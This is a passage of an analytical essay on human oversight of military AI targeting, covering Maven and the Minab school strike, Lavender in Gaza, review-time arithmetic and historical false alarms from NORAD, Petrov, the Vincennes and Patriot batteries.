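Some of the time saved comes from automating work that takes no military judgment, such as copying data. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move possible targets by hand between eight or nine systems, and that Maven now does this in one workflow. However, an officer who copies a target by hand has at least looked at it, and might notice something odd.

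Several people familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, also sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders. They did not say which targets Claude flagged or how often commanders rejected them. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If that is correct, it rules out automatic response, but commanders could still be giving only nominal approval to the machine's recommendations.

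### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American.

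The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school later had its own website. But American records still listed the site as military. Central Command worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times account summarised in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

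One American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the correction never reached the people who needed it.

Staff then entered the site into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, the record was already wrong when Maven processed it, and the software did not mistake a picture of a school for one of a base. Maven's maker, Palantir, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

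The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these people made an error of omission.

A missing alert is useful evidence only if the software would probably have raised one had there been a problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags eight of those ten and no others, an unflagged record has a 0.2% chance of being out of date. If the software does not check for old records, the chance is still 1%. An officer who sees no flag on a record cannot tell from the screen which of these applies.

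People further down the line did not catch the mistake either. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target, but their checks are not independent if they all start from the same label, and their approvals can then repeat the same error. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, who might have looked at the surroundings afresh, did not review the site. Hegseth had cut most of these teams, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve the group. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts.

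They also blamed haste. The administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. This pressure came from the government's own plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, not from a missile flying towards the United States. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about a crisis in which a leader has minutes to react, but it shows that a government can put its own staff under severe time pressure even when it chooses the day of the attack.

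The strike might have happened without AI, because officers working from paper lists could have used the same outdated record. No one has shown that slower preparation would have led someone to open a recent image, or that Maven's ranking, rather than the priorities people gave it, put the site on the first day's list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target, but the Pentagon has not released its findings.

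Regardless of the answer, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind it.

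After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some. If so, software could do part of the checking that some officers had wrongly assumed it already did.

### The hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the witnesses spent much of the hearing discussing whether human approval is still meaningful when decisions are made at machine speed.

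Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the speed also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

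Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Statistical systems can give very different outputs when their inputs change slightly, so a reviewer who has seen the software get one target right has less reason than he might think to trust it on a similar one.

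Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against treating AI as the source of every problem. AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such software might have detected the new wall in Minab if someone had run it on recent pictures and passed the result to the targeting staff.

The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good argument for human judgment but a weaker one against speed, since Ellison had very little time. But he could see the man's face directly, which an officer looking at a label on a screen cannot do.

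The witnesses gave informed opinions, but they had no figures on how often American officers reject a machine's recommendation or how often AI contributes to a mistaken strike. Klasing said the military itself has limited ability to find out how often AI contributes to such strikes.

### Gaza and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion before approving it, which has become the most widely quoted figure about hurried approval. A related system, Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets.

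The Israeli military denied the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote and do not investigate it further.

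When a program lists people who score above a cutoff, the main decision moves from the officer at the screen to whoever set the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores people on how likely they are to be militants. With a strict cutoff it lists 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. With a looser cutoff it lists 5,000 people, and 1,000 of them are mistakes. The second list is five times as long but contains 20 times as many mistakes. A commander who chooses the looser cutoff accepts those extra mistakes before anyone looks at the names, unless later checks remove them.

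Feldstein made the related point at the hearing that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people have set.

A high accepted error rate and hurried reviews could both explain errors in Gaza. A looser cutoff produces more names, which leaves less time to review each one unless the staff grows too. The public evidence does not establish how common 20-second approvals were, so it would be wrong to treat one officer's figure as the Israeli army's normal practice.

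### More material than anyone can read

The most basic reason commanders have come to depend on these systems is the volume of data. The Pentagon began its Maven project when drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, writes that a major command now receives far more data than people could sort.

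Maven combines more than 150 inputs. An officer who spent four minutes on each would need ten hours to review them all, and by then many would have changed, so he reads the software's summary. Relying on it is not necessarily automation bias, because his only alternative is to ignore most of the data.

A software summary limits what the commander can check. He can open the source behind a doubtful claim, but if the summary leaves out an important fact, nothing on the screen prompts him to look for it. To find it, he would have to search through the material that the software was supposed to spare him.

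### Fewer people to ask

Commanders with smaller staffs depend more on machine recommendations. A headquarters that runs its targeting with about 20 people, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did in exercises, cannot easily return to manual methods when the software fails or an officer distrusts it, because it no longer has the staff to do the work.

A political decision, not AI, led to the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. But the cuts had a similar effect on the officer who approves a target, who now has fewer colleagues likely to disagree with the software's recommendation. Officers who need help with the software may also get it from the supplier. Bloomberg reported that former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep Maven running on secure networks.

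### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the title phrase for a pattern in which AI determines which options reach a commander before he has weighed anything. Talbert imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and software that has highlighted a single building on the screen.

Suppose there are six possible targets and the commander could also wait. A commander with automation bias sees all seven choices but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, he sees only one target, which he can approve or reject. Teaching him to be more sceptical would help with automation bias but much less with the triage trap, because he does not know what the software has left out. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to show rival explanations, other targets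 and how uncertain their recommendations are, even if this takes longer.

During a training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, which used AI to watch a hotel's cameras. The man his side was looking for left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head down. The software gave that camera a low priority and promoted others where it had more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man from his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof that such failures are common.

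Human staffs, like software, filter the options a commander sees. But a commander can ask officers what they left out, and may hear them disagree. Software could in principle do better by keeping a complete record of what it discarded and why. Whether a commander relies too heavily on the software's selection depends a good deal on whether its designers let him see that record and whether he has time to read it.

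Similarly, in the Minab case, an analyst's doubt never reached the people who reviewed the target, reportedly because two databases were not connected. That problem is much older than AI, and a better computer system might have solved it.

### Thirty-six seconds

Even if reviewers see everything they need, they may get more targets than they can check. The time available for each is

minutes per proposal = 60 × reviewer-hours ÷ number of proposals

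Suppose the staff at a headquarters have a combined 10 hours a day to review proposals. If they receive 50, they can spend 12 minutes on each, enough to open some sources and look at a recent image. At 1,000 proposals, that falls to 36 seconds. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 1,000 would take 200 hours, or 20 people working ten hours each.

The number of missed mistakes can grow faster than the number of proposals. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those with 12 minutes per proposal but only 20% with 36 seconds. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time.

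| | 50 proposals a day | 1,000 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 12 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Wrong proposals | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 0.8 | 4 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0.2 | 16 |

The headquarters handles 20 times as many proposals and approves 80 times as many wrong ones. If the machine became ten times more accurate, the headquarters would still approve eight times as many wrong proposals as before.

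The headquarters could look briefly at every proposal and fully review only a few. A 30-second look at each would take 500 of its 600 minutes, leaving time for eight full reviews. This works well if the dangerous cases are easy to recognise. Minab probably was not, since a quick look at the record would have shown a familiar kind of military site.

If a basic check took 12 minutes, a ten-person civilian-harm team at Central Command could have checked 1,000 targets in two ten-hour days. The team's one remaining member would have needed 20 such days. The real reviews probably took longer, because they included mapping where civilians were and looking for less dangerous ways to attack.

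Staff can check many fixed targets months before a war, and software can do some of the checking. A commander can also limit attacks to the number of targets that people can properly review. But this means leaving some recommended targets alone, which is difficult if speed was the reason for buying the system.

### Losing practice, and refusing

Officers who rarely do a task themselves may become worse at noticing when a machine does it badly. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that systems built to reduce mental effort can encourage people to hand over judgments they should make themselves. She argues that placing a person in front of the machine can create a false sense of security.

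She also gives a case where handing over control is right. US Navy pilots monitor the catapult launch of an F/A-18 but must keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

Targeting officers get slower feedback than launch engineers, who have seen many launches and know within seconds whether each one succeeded. After a strike, an officer may not find out for months, if ever, whether the target was what the software suggested it was, so he has less opportunity to learn when to trust the machine. It is reasonable to fear that targeting staffs are losing skill, but nobody has published measurements of their unaided performance before and after they adopted Maven.

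Refusing a recommendation can also take more effort than accepting it. Talbert says that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve. He calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. An officer who refuses has to explain why to superiors who want results, and may have only a vague sense that something is wrong, while the machine has a score and a list of sources. If the target later attacks friendly troops, the officer's name is on the refusal, whereas if he approves a wrong target, he can at least say that he followed the system everyone uses.

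Other evidence suggests that people may not lean towards approval. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act, so an officer might prefer to refuse. Whether he fears blame more for approving or for refusing probably depends on what his superiors punish. An army that counts targets per day and never asks about rejected ones gives its officers a clear reason to approve.

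Talbert proposes requiring whoever authorises a strike to state in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment. He would also hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. Both steps would take little time, though he acknowledges that people under pressure may write a stock sentence instead of giving a specific reason.

### When every target is lawful

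The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that a large supply of targets can weaken restraint even if the machine is accurate and each strike is legal. More careful checking would not remove this danger. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that the laws of war forbid some attacks but do not require an army to carry out every attack they permit. Armies have often attacked far less than the law allowed, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they could not find more targets.

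AI removes part of the practical limit on how many targets a military can identify. In one illustration, a human staff might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year, about 180 times as many. The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If each attack passed that test and risked one civilian death, the total risk would rise from 100 deaths a year to 18,250, with every strike still legal.

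Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not an empirical finding. He is also sceptical of the common claim that officers simply approve what a machine suggests, partly because an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no sign of automation bias. The argument about restraint does not depend on that claim, because an officer could study every proposal carefully, approve only the lawful ones and still take part in far more destruction than his predecessors could have caused.

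The opening of the Iran war fits this argument but does not test it. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, so the demand for many targets came from political leaders. Without Maven, they might have accepted a smaller attack, hired more staff or used a less carefully prepared list. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without AI. Supplies of bombs and missiles also still limit the number of strikes.

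He and Shany discuss tightening the rules for strikes that rely on these systems. A law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or permit it only against especially valuable targets. Lawyers would have to define "valuable", and an enemy could respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

AI recommendations could escalate a crisis between armed states. Talbert notes that they can lead to strikes a commander might otherwise have skipped. A government that wants a limited response may find it harder to stop at ten targets when its staff can offer a thousand, and its rival will judge the response by its size.

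### What secrecy hides

Most of the evidence from these wars comes from people and organizations with a stake in how it is interpreted. Pentagon leaders want to defend the campaign and their use of AI, and Palantir wants to protect its product. The unnamed officials who described the Minab investigation may be telling the truth, but blaming software, haste or staff cuts could also shift attention from the agencies that failed to correct the record. Advocacy groups have their own aims, and Anthropic and the Pentagon both had reasons to describe the technology selectively because they were in a legal fight over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

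Many newspaper articles also rely on the same few people as sources. Zee News, the Hindustan Times and others repeated Bloomberg's account of the investigation, so their agreement is almost no extra evidence that it is accurate.

The full investigation could settle some of this. In March, Hegseth promised to share the truth once he had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the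 final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

Even a complete account of Minab would cover only one strike. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Klasing proposed adding that information to the reports. Military Times also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a platform for managing data on civilian harm.

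To begin to separate justified trust from nominal approval, researchers would need to know how many targets the machines proposed, how many proposals reviewers rejected, how long each review took, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong. The public now learns mainly about disasters. If an officer spent ten minutes on a proposal, found a school and rejected it, he would have prevented a disaster, but his decision would probably remain secret.

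## Past accidents and false alarms in automated systems

The Pentagon is still withholding its findings on Minab, but older accidents and false alarms, none of which involved modern AI, are better documented. Investigators have published several inquiries, and archives have released memos that officials wrote within days of an alarm. In some cases the machine was wrong and people doubted it in time. In others, people acted on the machine's mistake, or made a fatal mistake of their own even though the machine's data were correct.

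### November 1979: a realistic attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In White House papers titled *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live warning system and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false.

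*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes screens showing an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Other headquarters saw the same pattern because the same computers supplied all the screens. Their agreement therefore could not confirm the attack, although it made a local fault seem unlikely.

Officers at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute they noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had found none. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. According to Brown, officers firmly rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

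According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had already taken off by then. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, but the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none of them had, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks and could consult the records, but he was also defending his own department.

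Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. By its account, test software was already running on NORAD's computers, and its output reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's staff could never reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it.

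### June 1980: twos instead of zeros

At about 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions were to do so on any indication of an attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

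*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, explains the fault. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of their outgoing messages.

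Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. But the conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed up for several hours.

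On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. Bartholomew (1980), a State Department official, wrote in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that each alarm lasted about three minutes. He saw no serious risk of a mistaken launch, because the computer only gave warnings, like a burglar alarm, and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

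NORAD removed the missile counts from its test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This took a little longer, but the earlier rule had made the first response almost automatic.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible. Starting a bomber's engines is premature if nobody is attacking, but many further decisions separate it from a nuclear strike. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same alarms could have had worse results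 during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The senators also raised the opposite danger, that officers busy tracing false data might fail to recognise a real attack that followed it.

A rival can also react to the precautions. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the Soviet worry was hard to fault. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American alert before newspapers reported it. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to such an alert with one of their own, a US defence official could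 only say he hoped their safeguards were as good as America's.

### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American launch, and it soon showed five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

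Petrov judged the alarm false. Physics Today reports that he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, and that he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have detected the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. According to a press account held by the National Security Archive, he could not relax until the supposed time of impact, about 23 minutes after his decision. The usual explanation is that the satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

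Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would be massive was sensible, but it would have failed in Colorado in 1979, when the screens showed a massive attack and only the sensor data revealed the error. A small attack might also be real, for instance if an enemy fired a few missiles at the leadership first.

Petrov may deserve less credit for preventing a nuclear war than many accounts give him. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from several sources, according to an encyclopedia article reposted by RallyPoint. His superiors might therefore have waited for radar confirmation too. However, Russia has an interest in making its system look safe, and much of the public account comes from Petrov's own later interviews.

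### What Perimeter did

Soviet leaders also feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Perimeter was not a computer that would have started a nuclear war by itself, though people sometimes describe it that way.

The Perimeter system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If explosions had occurred and contact was lost, launch authority passed to a few duty officers deep in a bunker. This transfer was automatic, but the officers had to fire the command rockets themselves, which would then transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the high command also had to give its permission in advance during a crisis.

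Those officers' consent could have been only nominal, because with their superiors silent they would have had little to go on except the system's own indications. The National Security Archive reports that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation for launch orders.

Perimeter might also have made an early launch less likely, because a leader who expected retaliation even if he died had less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Russia has not declassified the records that would show how the system worked in practice.

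### The *Vincennes*: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues summarise the case as a crew rejecting a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found a more complicated sequence of events. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards the ship. The captain acted on these reports, although the correct figures were available on consoles a few steps away.

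One mistake probably began with the equipment. An operator had pointed the device that reads identification signals at the airport and left it there as the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground. The ship's large screens also did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays and compare successive numbers to tell whether the airliner was climbing. Fogarty's team blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

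The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, who was not in the gun battle, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. More automation, such as a display that clearly showed the airliner was climbing, might have saved it. But a system that fired by itself would have been safe only if its rules also required more than an unanswered radio warning and a flight path towards the ship before attacking.

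### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Both of its crew died. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile because its flight path fitted a very broad description of one. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working. The battery also lacked full communications, so its operators could not draw on the wider radar picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

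On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on the screen, but there was no missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not give an order to shoot. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. By this account the shootdown was an automatic response in the strict sense, though people had chosen the mode.

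Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar was targeting him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. The pilot and the Patriot crews responsible for the two shootdowns had all taken an automated warning as proof of an enemy.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot's performance. It found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and run the system largely automatically. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, which would leave no time for manual control. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

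The board also explained why even rare errors were likely to happen eventually. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries had millions of opportunities to misidentify an aircraft. If each opportunity carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, two million opportunities would produce two such mistakes on average.

### Machines trading with machines

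The best-documented failure of interacting automated systems happened in the US financial markets on 6 May 2010. Staff of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 pm a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, for example, a 9% rule doubles sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even if no new buyers have appeared.

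Prices fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The pause applied to everyone in one market, which began to recover just afterwards. The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers a chance to return, but nobody can test what would have happened without it. Separate pauses by individual firms made matters worse elsewhere. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and as they withdrew, some individual shares lost almost all their buyers and a few traded for a cent.

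One exchange ran the market in the falling contract and could stop every participant at once under rules they had accepted. Hostile armies have no common operator, which weakens the analogy with flash war and means that any military pause would depend on agreement between them. A missile strike also can't be reversed, while the exchanges were able to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

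Investigators could also obtain time-stamped records from all sides, which rivals in a war would be unlikely to share. Even with these records, the explanation remained incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to related offences, though experts disagree about how much he affected the market that day.

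### Why doubt worked in some cases

| Case | What misled people | Time | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data resembling a full attack | Under 6 minutes to reject it | Direct satellite and radar data, which officers checked |
| NORAD, 1980 | Random missile counts | About 3 minutes per alarm | Direct sensor data, which officers checked |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Five false launches | About 23 minutes to supposed impact | Ground radar, available some minutes later |
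| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Mistaken reports by the crew | About 7 minutes from take-off | Correct Aegis data, which the captain did not check |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | About 1 minute | Little, because communications were poor |

The American warning officers did well partly because their organisation had given them separate sources of data and enough time to compare them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither, so it would be unfair to conclude that only the warning officers had good judgment.

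The *Vincennes* crew had several minutes and data from a working system, but these were not enough to prevent the mistake. The crew was under attack and expected more, whereas the NORAD alarms came in peacetime. In a serious crisis, warning officers' state of mind would be closer to that of the *Vincennes* crew.

Air-defence crews also have more reason to fire early. If they hesitate, their battery may be destroyed within a minute, and a mistaken shot kills the people in one aircraft, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. Success in rejecting nuclear alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often people would reject a false warning in a fast conventional battle.

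### What the records leave out

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in each. Hart and Goldwater's figures show the ordinary work, which outsiders rarely see. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the equipment, and another 147, almost two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. They resolved nearly all of these possible threats without anyone outside the warning system hearing about them.

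*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo from March 1980, describes a routine success in handling a missile warning. Soviet forces had launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Commanders held a conference and ended it after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

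The record of failures is also incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had logged these errors before June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, including one on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater list only four, and a White House memo written on 6 June, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers had contained the alarm before it reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

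Some incidents took decades to become public. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning, and he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive published the papers on his experience more than forty years later, in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

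Sources disagree about the date of one famous false alarm. In a much-repeated story, Brzezinski learned by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and was about to wake Carter when a final call told him it was a false alarm. The former defence secretary Robert Gates told the story in his memoirs. The National Security Archive dated it to November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, because the June alarm began in the middle of the night and the faulty chip would have produced a number made up only of 2s and 0s.

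How safe an automated system appears can depend on what is counted. The Defense Science Board credited the Patriot with nine successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its eleven engagements were mistakes. Those two mistakes were a tiny fraction of 1% of its millions of opportunities to misidentify an aircraft. The 18% measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, while the smaller figure measures the danger to a friendly aircraft flying past a battery.

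The sample for nuclear warning is small, and it is biased because a failure that led to war might have left nobody to study the records. Suppose officers faced five serious alarms, as in GAO's list, and correctly rejected all five. If their check failed 45% of the time, they would have had a 5% chance of getting all five right (0.55 to the fifth power). Five successes are therefore consistent with a very good check and just barely consistent with a poor one. A failed check would not have been enough to start a war, because the president would still have had to order a launch.

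## Experiments on people: do they follow the machine?

Five false alarms are too few to show how often people catch a machine's mistake. Researchers can collect more cases by giving hundreds of people the same task, deliberately giving some of them wrong advice and counting who follows it. They also know the right answer, which outsiders rarely learn in a war. But the experiments are less realistic, because participants are not in danger and nobody dies if they get it wrong.

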